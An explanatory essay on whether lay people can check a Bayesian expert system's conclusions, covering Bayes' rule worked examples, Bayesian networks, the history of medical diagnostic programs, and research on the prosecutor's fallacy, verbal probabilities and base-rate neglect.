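# Can Lay People Check the Conclusions of a Bayesian Expert System?

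## What a Bayesian expert system does and what it takes to check one

A Bayesian expert system is a computer program that uses a starting probability and evidence to calculate how probable a conclusion is. Researchers built the first ones for medical diagnosis in the 1960s. A doctor enters a patient's symptoms and test results, and the program returns a probability for each disease it covers. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman who helped found the theory of reasoning with probabilities.

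Most people who must decide whether to accept such a conclusion are lay people, meaning they have no practical training in probability. They include patients, jurors and managers, as well as most doctors and judges, despite their expertise in their own fields. Whether they can check the conclusion depends on what there is to check, which is easiest to see in a case small enough to work through by hand.

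### The calculation for one piece of evidence

Suppose 1% of the people who come to a clinic for testing have a certain condition. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. A woman tests positive. What is the probability that she has the condition?

The 1% is the base rate, or prior probability, which is how probable the hypothesis is before the evidence in the case is considered. The 80% and the 10% are conditional probabilities, each the probability of one thing given that another is true. In symbols, the 80% is P(positive | condition) = 0.80, where the bar means "given". The answer to the question about the woman is the conditional probability with the terms reversed, P(condition | positive). This is the posterior probability, which is how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence.

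The shortest route to it goes through odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% makes odds of 1 to 99. The weight of the test result is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here that is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

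posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1:99 by 8 gives 8:99. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns these odds back into a probability of 8/107, or about 7.5%. The positive result has raised the probability from 1%, but the woman still most likely doesn't have the condition, because 10% of the large healthy group is more people than 80% of the small sick group. A negative result would have had a likelihood ratio of 20% over 90%, or 2/9, and would have lowered the probability to about 0.2%.

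The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that hypothesis H and evidence E both hold equals P(H | E) × P(E), and it also equals P(E | H) × P(H). Setting these products equal and dividing by P(E) gives P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the equation for H by the one for "not H" cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form, so nobody needs to know how common positive results are overall.

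*How Humans Process Uncertain Knowledge* (Hink and Woods, 1987), a review for people who build expert systems, describes how the rule can be applied to several findings in turn, with the posterior odds after one finding becoming the prior odds for the next. This requires the findings to be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one finding gives no further information about the other. A second positive from an independent test with the same error rates would raise the woman's odds from 8:99 to 64:99, a probability of about 39%. If the second test only reread the same contaminated sample, it would add no information, and her probability would stay at 7.5%.

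### From one finding to a network

Real cases involve many findings, some of which depend on one another. The usual tool for such cases is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node and an arrow from one node to another usually means that the first variable directly influences the second. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. A node with no incoming arrows has only a base rate. A computer calculates posterior probabilities from the diagram and the tables.

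*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) reproduces a well-known toy network for lung cancer that is small enough to work through. Arrows run from air pollution and smoking to cancer, and from cancer to two effects, a positive X-ray and shortness of breath. In the network's probability tables, 30% of patients smoke and 10% live with high pollution. The probability of cancer ranges from 0.1% for a non-smoker in clean air to 5% for a smoker in polluted air. An X-ray is positive in 90% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without. Shortness of breath occurs in 65% of patients with cancer and 30% of those without. These tables give the following probabilities of cancer.

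| What the user has entered | Probability of lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% |
| Positive X-ray | 5.0% |
| Positive X-ray, short of breath | 10.3% |
| Positive X-ray, short of breath, smoker | 24.4% |
| Positive X-ray, short of breath, non-smoker | 2.8% |

The first steps use the same multiplication as before. The X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and shortness of breath one of about 2.2. Smoking changes the base rate to which these ratios are applied, which is 3.2% for smokers and 0.3% for everyone else. Evidence about an effect also changes the probability of its causes, against the direction of the arrows. Before the user learns whether the patient smokes, the X-ray and shortness of breath together raise the probability of smoking from 30% to about 35%.

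A Bayesian network is attractive because it needs fewer numbers than a full description of the same variables. Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, an introduction for readers with little probability theory, points out that a full description of five yes-or-no variables takes 31 numbers. His five-node example needs 10, as does the lung-cancer network. With ten variables, the full description takes 1,023 numbers and the network takes 21.

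The saving comes from the arrows that the builder leaves out, and each missing arrow is a claim about the world. In the lung-cancer network, smoking leads to breathlessness only through cancer. This is false, because smokers also get bronchitis. The omission makes the 24.4% in the table too high, since breathlessness in a smoker is weaker evidence of cancer than the network implies. A nurse could spot the omission from the diagram without doing any arithmetic.

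### How medicine adopted, dropped and readopted the method

In 1959, Ledley and Lusted proposed using Bayes' rule for medical diagnosis. To simplify the problem, they assumed that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that all findings are conditionally independent given the disease. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes the programs of this kind that followed, which covered heart disease, kidney failure and acute abdominal pain. The British surgeon F. T. de Dombal developed the program for abdominal pain. According to the commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, it used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of seven diseases from the patient's history and physical examination.

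Most of these early programs did well in evaluations, and several diagnosed more accurately than experienced physicians, but such programs didn't always do as well at other hospitals. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a Bayesian program for abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56 to 62%, compared with 65% for the clinicians. Sutton concluded that such systems had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. Using Bayes' rule correctly evidently does little to guarantee accurate conclusions.

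By the early 1970s, critics had singled out the independence assumption. Heckerman and colleagues report that one group found a program became less accurate as its list of findings grew, and traced this to findings that were not independent. Such doubts led researchers in artificial intelligence away from probability. The best-known result was MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. Its builders recount in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they first used Bayes' rule to give meaning to the weights in their program, then rejected a purely probabilistic reading. They settled on "certainty factors", numbers from −1 to 1 attached to if-then rules. Each was an expert's estimate of how far a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a conclusion.

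MYCIN's certainty factors departed from probability less than they seemed to. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that the original definition of the factors contradicted the formulas MYCIN used to combine them, and that with definitions that do fit the formulas, the factors are rescaled likelihood ratios. Edward Shortliffe, who had designed the certainty-factor model with Bruce Buchanan, later judged with Heckerman, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, that Bayesian networks (which they call belief networks) overcome many of the model's limitations.

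Pathfinder is a Bayesian expert system that helps pathologists identify lymph node diseases from what they see under the microscope. Work on it began in 1983 at Stanford and the University of Southern California. It covers more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features, and the 1992 version contained over 14,000 probabilities, some as small as one in a million. Measuring them all by experiment would have cost too much, so most came from expert judgment. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* found the program as good at diagnosis as the expert whose judgment it relied on. That is a good result for a general pathologist with no such expert nearby, but anyone who wants to check the inputs will mostly find a specialist's opinions.

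In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands of a computer consultant on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" ranked next to last, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

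The 146 doctors were not a representative sample of the profession. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied from a group of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. More importantly, the survey is evidence that doctors wanted to check conclusions, but it didn't test whether they could use an explanation to tell a good conclusion from a bad one.

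### Which of today's systems are Bayesian

Much current software gives lay people a probability, but only some of it works in the way described so far. Most clinical risk models, such as those that estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack within ten years, are regression equations fitted to the records of past patients. They calculate a probability without multiplying prior odds by a likelihood ratio. The equations still include a base rate, because the fitted figures reflect how common the disease was among those patients.

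Software for analyzing DNA mixtures, which are stains containing DNA from several people, comes closer. The main programs use Bayesian statistics internally but report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. They leave the prior odds to the court, so a juror misreads the ratio by taking it as the probability that the suspect left the trace.

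A language model that answers a question and adds that it is 90% sure is the furthest from the pattern. It generates the figure in much the same way as the rest of its text, and the reader has no table or base rate to inspect. The label "Bayesian" is also a weak guide. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* notes that Bayesian networks are named for their use of Bayes' rule, and that someone who uses one need not be committed to Bayesian methods in general.

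### Recomputing, noticing and acting

The question of whether lay people can check a conclusion covers at least three abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

One way to check the system's answer is to recompute it. A person can do this by hand in a minute for the clinic example. With 14,000 probabilities it is hopeless, and Charniak warns that even a computer takes too long on some networks of a few tens of nodes. Recomputing catches arithmetic errors, which programs rarely make, but it misses an unsuitable base rate, because anyone who repeats the calculation with the same rate will get the same unsuitable answer.

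Noticing that an answer is wrong matters more and often takes no calculation, as with the missing link from smoking to breathlessness. Surprise usually prompts people to notice, but it can have several causes. Suermondt and Cooper's *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* lists four reasons why a conclusion may surprise its user. There may be too many findings to combine mentally, the findings may conflict, the user may not see the chain of reasoning that links them to the conclusion, or the user and the system's builders may disagree about what the findings mean. Only the last of these need involve a fault in the system.

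Experiments can easily fail to measure whether people can check a system's conclusions. Suermondt and Cooper gave 13 anaesthesia residents and medical students a network's conclusions with and without explanations. To avoid misleading anyone, they chose only cases in which the network ranked the correct diagnosis first, and they say that improvement in their study means closer agreement with the program. A participant who believed everything on the screen would therefore have scored as well as one who scrutinised it.

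Users also have to act well on the system's answer. Heckerman and colleagues imagine a patient with a 90% probability of mononucleosis, which is benign, and a 10% probability of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Waiting lowers the chance of survival if the disease is Hodgkin's, but treatment is highly invasive and would be unnecessary nine times in ten. Two patients could accept both figures and reasonably choose differently. Pathfinder's builders found that its recommended diagnosis could change significantly when they replaced one patient's preferences with another's, so they let the program give probabilities and suggest further observations, but not name a diagnosis. A reader may therefore understand a probability and still decide badly, or may decide well even when the probability is somewhat off.

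### The checker's tasks

Hink and Woods cite seven ways, listed by the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, in which a person's Bayesian reasoning can go wrong. The person can choose the wrong hypotheses, misjudge probabilities, misuse prior odds, use poor likelihood ratios, miscalculate, search incompletely for evidence, or misinterpret the result. An expert system reliably removes only the calculation errors. The other six kinds of error can still come from its builders' choices or its user's reasoning. For instance, a program that covers seven diseases will divide its probability among those seven even when the patient has an eighth.

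Someone checking a finished conclusion still has six tasks to do. The example of the woman with the positive test can illustrate all of them.

1. Read the number. The 7.5% is the probability that she has the condition, given her positive result. It is not the test's error rate, nor the share of sick people whom the test detects.
2. Check the base rate. The 1% may suit people who come for routine screening. If she belongs to a group in which one person in ten has the condition, the same test result gives odds of 8:9, or 47%.
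3. Weigh the evidence. A likelihood ratio of 8 should move the odds eightfold, and the checker has to judge whether this test deserves that much influence and whether the conclusion has moved accordingly.
4. Look for overlap. Two positive results justify 39% only if the second is independent of the first.
5. Add one's own knowledge. She may have a symptom that nobody entered. It should count, but only once, and only if the system hasn't already used it in another form.
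6. Consult the record. Her own outcome will settle little, because 7.5% is compatible with her being ill and with her being well. The useful evidence is what happened to the many earlier patients who received a similar figure, and whether about 7 or 8 in every hundred of them turned out to have the condition. The name for that agreement is calibration.

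## Reading the stated probability correctly

The 80% and the 7.5% from the clinic example are easy to confuse because both count the same people, the 8 of every 1,000 tested who are ill and test positive. These 8 are 80% of the 10 people who are ill and 7.5% of the 107 who test positive. Someone who reads the 80% as the woman's chance of being ill commits the inversion error, mistaking the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis for the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

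The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule. Dividing both sides by P(E | H) gives P(H | E) / P(E | H) = P(H) / P(E), so the two probabilities are equal only when the hypothesis and the evidence are equally probable. At the clinic, 1% of people are ill and 10.7% test positive, so reading the 80% as the probability of illness makes it 10.7 times too high. At a specialist's practice where a third of the patients were ill, a third would also test positive and both probabilities would be 80%, so a doctor there could confuse them for years without finding out.

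### Doctors and the accuracy of a test

Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians use a mammogram to decide whether to biopsy a breast lump. He concluded that many of them make major errors with probabilities and that these errors threaten the quality of care. Part of the problem was what they read. Brilliant's *Bayesian Theory in Science and Math*, an online teaching page, repeats some of the phrases Eddy quoted, such as "The accuracy of mammography is approximately 90%". A reader can't tell which group this is 90% of. The clinic's test has at least five percentages that a careless writer might call its accuracy or its error rate.

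| Percentage | What it is |
|---|---|
| 80% | Share of ill people who test positive |
| 10% | Share of healthy people who test positive |
| 90% | Share of all people tested who get a correct result |
| 7.5% | Share of people testing positive who are ill |
| 92.5% | Share of people testing positive who are healthy |

One could honestly call this test 90% accurate even though more than nine in ten of its positive results are wrong. Naming the group that the percentage describes avoids this confusion, as in "of the people who test positive, 7.5% have the condition". A later section covers the evidence for going further and giving counts of people instead of percentages.

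Pannell Discussions' *Reasoning with probabilities* (2011), a post on a researcher's blog, describes how 24 doctors answered a problem of this kind, in which 0.8% of the women had cancer. Only four came close, and by far the most common answer was 90%. The post dismisses 90% as what "would be the answer if all women had cancer", but the answer would then be 100%, because every woman with a positive result would have cancer. With a test that detects 90% of cancers, 90% would be the share of women who test positive, so the blogger has fallen into the same confusion the post warns against.

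Twenty-four doctors are too few to show how common the error is in the profession, but the exact figure a person gives helps identify their mistake. In the clinic example, someone who inverts the conditional probability answers 80%, while someone who understands both percentages but starts from even odds instead of 1% answers 89%.

### From a match to guilt

In court, the error usually starts from the rarity of a match. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describe an experienced prosecutor who insisted to one of them that if 10% of people share the culprit's blood type, a suspect who has it is 90% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor had mistaken the probability of a match given innocence for the probability of innocence given a match, an error they named the prosecutor's fallacy. If the other evidence puts the probability of guilt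 at 20%, the match raises it to 71%.

To see whether jurors might reason in this way, the researchers gave 144 students a written case about a masked man who robbed a liquor store. The police had arrested someone nearby who fitted the description, and his hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the discarded ski mask. Half the students read that there was only a 2% chance that his hair would match if he was innocent. The other half read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. In the first group, 16 of 72 students (22%) put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, compared with 3 of 72 (4%) in the second. When asked for reasons, some students thought that 98% followed directly from the 2%, and others thought that there was only a 2% chance that someone else had committed the crime.

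Subtracting 2% from 100% gives the right answer only for someone who already put the probability of guilt at about 50%. The students started at 25% on average, and Bayes' rule would have given an average of 93%. So 98% was fairly close in this case, and closer than the 63% that the students as a whole reached. The fallacy is harmful when there is little other evidence. From a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, the same hair match raises the probability of guilt to less than 5%.

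*Probabilistic Scientific Evidence* reports two studies, with 233 psychology students and 223 mock jurors, in which people made many mistakes on questions about probabilistic evidence but showed no sign of the prosecutor's fallacy. These studies tested whether jurors confused the evidence with the burden of proof, which is different from counting answers of exactly 98%. Together with the effect of wording in the robbery case, this suggests that whether the fallacy appears depends heavily on how the probability is worded and how researchers test for the mistake.

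Legal training doesn't reliably prevent misreadings. De Keijser, Elffers and colleagues (2009), in *Bijkans begrepen?* (roughly, "Almost understood?"), gave fictitious forensic reports with likelihood ratios to Dutch criminal judges, defence lawyers and forensic professionals. The judges and lawyers understood the ratios poorly, mainly because of the prosecutor's fallacy. The forensic professionals did much better but still made many mistakes. Yet participants rated their own understanding highly, so asking judges whether a report is clear will not reveal whether they have misread it.

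More recent work with fingerprint reports supports this, though it covers misunderstandings of every kind. In *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals*, 269 people, from crime scene investigators to judges, got about a quarter of the comprehension questions wrong. A follow-up, *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by professionals and students*, found no significant difference between these professionals and 96 students of law and crime investigation. Legal professionals did better than crime investigators.

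Reports differ in which number they give. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* explains that many experts give only the likelihood ratio because the prior odds depend on all the other information in the case, which lies outside their expertise. Paternity analysts often go further. According to *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments*, they may assume even prior odds and convert a likelihood ratio of 1 million into a 0.999999 probability that the man is the father. This likelihood ratio means that the findings are a million times more probable if he is the father than if another man is. The 0.999999 figure is a posterior probability and holds only if even prior odds were a reasonable assumption.

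Readers need to check the hypothesis as carefully as the evidence. A very high probability that a stain contains the suspect's DNA is not the probability that he committed the crime, or even that he was in the room, since other people and objects can carry DNA from place to place. *Current state*, a review of how scientists assess DNA that may have been transferred, finds that courts, with a few exceptions, don't seem to understand well how little the usual tests reveal about how the DNA got there.

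Forensic experts can at least word the evidence so that people are less likely to invert the probability. In the robbery case, replacing "a 2% chance if he were innocent" with a share of the population and a head count removed most of the answers of 98%. The section on weighing evidence covers whether it also helps for the expert to explain the error to the jury.

### The defence attorney's fallacy

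The head count can lead people to the opposite mistake of thinking that the match proves nothing because 20,000 people in the city have matching hair. Thompson and Schumann first heard this argument from a defence lawyer and called it the defence attorney's fallacy. In the robbery case, 17% of the students who read the head count did not change their estimate of guilt after learning of the match, compared with 8% of those who read the other wording, a difference that could be due to chance.

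A second experiment tested the argument directly. Seventy-three students read about a murderer who had left blood of a type found in 1% of people. A detective put the probability that a bandaged neighbour was guilty at 10%, and then learned that the neighbour had the same blood type. Bayes' rule raises the detective's estimate from 10% to 92%. The students read one argument that the probability of guilt was 99%, and another that the evidence had little relevance because some 2,000 people in the city had that blood type. Twenty-nine per cent judged the first argument correct, and 68% judged the second correct. Only 16 students rejected both. Two-thirds said at least once that the detective should not change his estimate, while 4% ever chose 99%.

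The argument is persuasive because its arithmetic is correct. If the police knew nothing else, and anyone in a city of 200,000 might have done it, the neighbour's probability of guilt after the match would be about 1 in 2,000. But before the match it would have been 1 in 200,000, so the blood type multiplies it by a hundred. The police also know that the neighbour had a fresh wound and lived near the victim, which is true of hardly any of the other 2,000 people with that blood type.

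Some of the students who didn't change their estimates may have had other reasons. Nearly half of those who had read only the argument for 99% also wanted no change, and the researchers suspect that they sensed a flaw in the argument and rejected the blood evidence along with it. Someone checking an expert system could make this mistake by rejecting a bad interpretation of a likelihood ratio and then treating the ratio as 1, as if the evidence were irrelevant.

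### A percentage of what?

A probability for a single event, such as "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow", leaves out the class of cases the percentage refers to. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days that follow weather like today's. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities whether the forecast meant this, rain for 30% of the time, or rain in 30% of the region (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' reading. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, people most often rated "30% of the time" the most appropriate reading and the meteorologists' reading the least appropriate. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, a few people said that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain.

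The list of options seems to have influenced the answers. In an earlier American study with longer, more careful wording, only 3% of students chose the time reading and 3% the area reading. The misunderstanding also had little effect on when people said they would take an umbrella, which was at an average 56% chance of rain for those who gave the correct reading and 51% for those who gave the area reading.

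Misreading a probability can matter more when it describes a medical risk. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many took this to mean that 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters would go wrong. He began telling them instead that three to five of every ten patients have such a problem, which seemed to make them less anxious.

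A Bayesian expert system's probability applies to the group of people who match what the user has entered. The lung-cancer network's figure for one patient can change with each new entry without any of the figures being wrong, because each describes a different group of patients. A clear report would include the entries with the result, such as "of 100 smokers with a positive X-ray and shortness of breath, about 24 have lung cancer".

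Gigerenzer and colleagues likewise recommend that weather forecasts state what the percentage refers to and what it doesn't. They expected this to reduce misunderstanding easily, but they didn't test it. Their survey suggests that familiarity alone isn't enough. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives chose the correct reading only slightly more often (a correlation of 0.2).

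### Words instead of numbers

Many writers use words instead of numbers to avoid false precision, but this creates a larger problem because official scales don't agree on what "likely" means. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 66 to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60 to 90% at NATO. American intelligence agencies use 55 to 80%. Readers also interpret the word differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, suggests that one person may consistently take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%.

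The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested the IPCC's probability words on almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) reports that readers in every sample took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when each sentence gave the range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu also recommends moving the boundaries of the scale to fit ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, a scale built from American readers' own definitions matched about 40% of interpretations, compared with 26% for the official scale.

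*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with 924 people and sentences from American intelligence reports. Participants gave the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant, and the researchers measured its overlap with the official range. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with numbers added in brackets. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%, and a box that appeared under the mouse pointer raised it to 40%. Fewer than half of the people who had the link or the box used it even once.

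The task in this experiment was close to copying, since people in the best group had the official range in front of them when they stated what the authors meant. Yet 18% of their best estimates still fell outside it. An expert system has already calculated a number, so it should print that number and put any word beside it rather than in its place.

Two phrases can direct readers' attention differently even when readers take them to mean similar probabilities. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared "unlikely" with "there is a small possibility". In one of their experiments, 481 British residents took these to mean 24% and 19% on average. But when they had to pick a reason to complete a forecast, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those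 who read "a small possibility". Both phrases fairly describe a 7.5% chance that the woman at the clinic is ill, but "unlikely" may lead her to think of reasons to skip the follow-up test, while "a small possibility" may lead her to think of reasons to take it.

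## Checking the base rate

The woman at the clinic can understand exactly what her 7.5% means and still not notice how much it depends on the 1% base rate used to calculate it. If she belonged to a group in which 10% of people have the condition, the same result would mean a 47% chance that she was ill, even though the test would be no more accurate. Among 1,000 such people, 80 of the 100 who are ill would test positive, and so would 90 of the 900 who are healthy.

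| Base rate | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

Raising the base rate from 1% to 10% multiplies the prior odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9, so it also multiplies the posterior odds by 11, whatever the patient's findings are. A system with an unsuitable base rate gets everyone's odds wrong by the same factor, and entering more findings doesn't remove the error, though very strong evidence makes it matter less. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the two base rates give posterior probabilities of 99.0% and 99.9%.

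Users have little reason to think about the base rate, because the builder chose it earlier and may not show it on the screen. They pay more attention to the findings, which they enter themselves and which change the probability as they watch. In a Bayesian network, users can see the base rate by clearing all the findings. The lung-cancer network then gives 1.2%, and a nurse on a ward where one patient in five has lung cancer would know at once that it was built for a different group of patients.

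But people often give a base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires, even when it is printed in front of them. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. According to *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, the first wave of research on such problems, led by Ward Edwards, found that people were conservative, meaning that they changed their beliefs less than the evidence warranted. The second wave, led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, found base-rate neglect.

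### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful and ambitious man of 45 who took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

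A reader can score the answers without knowing how strongly an interest in mathematical puzzles suggests that a man is an engineer. The prior odds that he was an engineer were 3:7 in the first group and 7:3 in the second, which differ by a factor of 5.44. Both groups read the same description, so the likelihood ratio cancels out and their posterior odds should also differ by a factor of 5.44. The first group's average estimate was 50%, so the second group's should have been about 84%, but it was 55%.

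The participants understood the base rate. When asked about a man they had been told nothing about, they correctly answered 30% in one group and 70% in the other. They were also asked about Dick, who was described as 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to give no hint of his profession, yet participants in both groups put the probability at 50%. A few uninformative sentences were enough to make people ignore a base rate they had otherwise used correctly.

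The instructions may have encouraged people to rely on the descriptions, since they mentioned a panel of experts who had done the same task very accurately. That might explain why people put a lot of weight on Jack's hobbies, but it doesn't explain their answers about Dick, because someone who learns nothing from a description has only the base rate to use.

In the other standard problem, a cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85% of cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness says that the cab was green. The court tests the witness and finds that he identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Multiplying the prior odds of 15:85 by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 60:85, or a 41% probability that the cab was green. The cab was therefore still more likely blue, although the most common answer is that it was green with 80% probability.

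Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, used the same numbers without the story. They told 64 students in California that 15 of 100 projects were successes and that a test of each project was 80% reliable, and they paid for good answers. Fifty-six per cent of the students put the probability of success at 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one, as if half the projects had been successes. Fewer than 5% gave the correct answers, 41% and 4%. About 8% made the opposite mistake and answered 15% whatever the test result.

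A person can arrive at 80% through two different mistakes. They may overlook the base rate and start from even odds, or they may make the inversion error and take the witness's 80% accuracy for the probability that he is right this time. These mistakes lead to different answers in the clinic problem but to the same answer here, because the witness is equally accurate with both colours. An answer of 80% to the cab problem therefore doesn't show which mistake the person made.

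Using the base rate doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015), in *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, pooled 1,773 answers that 500 people had given to 19 problems, including the cab problem. One of the most common wrong strategies was to multiply the base rate by the share of true cases that the test detects. At the clinic, 1% times 80% is 0.8%, which is the share of all the people tested who are ill and test positive. If it were also the woman's chance of being ill, her positive result would have lowered that chance from the 1% base rate.

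### Why people leave it out

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance, which they called representativeness. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky, gives the example of Steve, who may be a librarian or a farmer. The number of farmers does not affect how closely Steve resembles a typical librarian, so a person who judges probability by resemblance leaves out the base rate.

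An experiment in the 1973 paper tested this directly. In it, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, self-centred student who wrote dull prose and liked corny puns. They ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. Their average ranking correlated 0.97 with a second group's ranking of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field, and −0.65 with a third group's estimates of how many students each field had. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the third group estimated that humanities and education together had about three times as many students.

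The students didn't even trust the sketch. They knew it came from a type of personality test, and they estimated that predictions from such tests would pick the right field only 23% of the time. In a follow-up, Kahneman and Tversky told some participants that people like them got 55% of these predictions right, and told others that the figure was 27%. The participants told 27% were less confident in their first choices (56% compared with 70%), but their rankings were no closer to the base rates. A warning on a report that a test is unreliable might likewise make readers less sure of their answer without making them look for the base rate.

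Resemblance explains people's answers about Tom and Jack better than their answers about the cab, since a witness's statement doesn't resemble a green cab. A second explanation is that people use a base rate when it seems to be part of the cause and ignore it when it seems incidental. The fact that 15% of cabs are green only describes the fleet, while the fact that green cabs are involved in 15% of accidents suggests something about how their drivers behave. The arithmetic is the same for both, but experiments have found that people tend to use base rates that seem causal and to drop incidental ones once they have more specific evidence.

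Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage describe a related experiment on mammograms. Some participants read that a harmless cyst could cause a positive result in a woman without cancer. About 45% of them found the correct answer, compared with about 25% of those given no explanation, though the false-positive rate was the same in both versions. Most participants still got it wrong, but a builder could easily add a similar explanation to a report.

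Under either explanation, people might still correct themselves with enough practice. The Californian students repeated the task for 200 rounds, learned after each one whether the project had succeeded, and could see the whole record on the screen. Their average answer after a positive test fell from 64% to 54%, so on average they still thought success more likely than failure. A second group of 64 students received the same kind of feedback but were never told the base rate or the reliability of the test. They ended at 46%, closer to the correct 41%, so having that information had made the first group less accurate.

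Esponda and colleagues blame a wrong mental model, an understanding of the problem that misses something important but still makes a person confident. A student who believes that an 80% reliable test is enough to give the answer has no reason to study the record. When the researchers let new groups lock in their answer for all the remaining rounds, only half of those who knew the inputs looked at more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't. Telling people after the first round that their answer was wrong, without saying why, lowered the final average to 43%. A running count of how often positive tests had turned out to be successes lowered it to 44%.

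This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that doctors or managers will notice a bad base rate after working with a system for years. They rarely learn every outcome, let alone within seconds, and usually nobody tells them that their first understanding was mistaken. What they learn with one set of numbers also may not carry over to another. In a simpler task in *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023), participants had to learn to raise their estimate after a positive signal and lower it after a negative one. Only half of those who learned this still did it when the numbers changed.

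### Is neglect universal, and is it always a mistake?

By 1988, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank thought the central question was when and why people neglect base rates, no longer whether they do. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, went further and argued that the fallacy had been oversold. On his reading of the experiments, including the one with engineers and lawyers, people almost always use base rates to some extent. They use them more when the rates are reliable, learned from experience, or presented as counts. He also argued that few real tasks fit Bayes' rule neatly enough for a departure from it to count as an error.

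The first claim depends partly on what one compares the results with. The 5-point difference between the groups in the lawyer problem is statistically significant, so the base rate did influence people. But it changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2, where Bayes' rule requires 5.44. It is fair to say either that people use base rates or that they neglect them, but the second description is the useful one for someone checking an expert system, because a check that catches so little of the difference will miss most unsuitable base rates.

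Koehler's point about experience has held up better. The students who had to learn from the record alone came close to the right answer. But a reader of an expert system's report is usually in the same position as the other group, with written numbers and no record to learn from.

Later work suggests that the debate should have focused on differences between people rather than on the average. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, point out that almost all the evidence came from problems with extremely low base rates and very accurate tests. They tried a much wider range of problems and still found base-rate neglect, but its extent varied widely. One group ignored the base rate almost entirely, and another took almost full account of it. A Bayesian model fitted the second group's answers best, while the first group's answers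 looked more like a weighted sum of the numbers in the problem.

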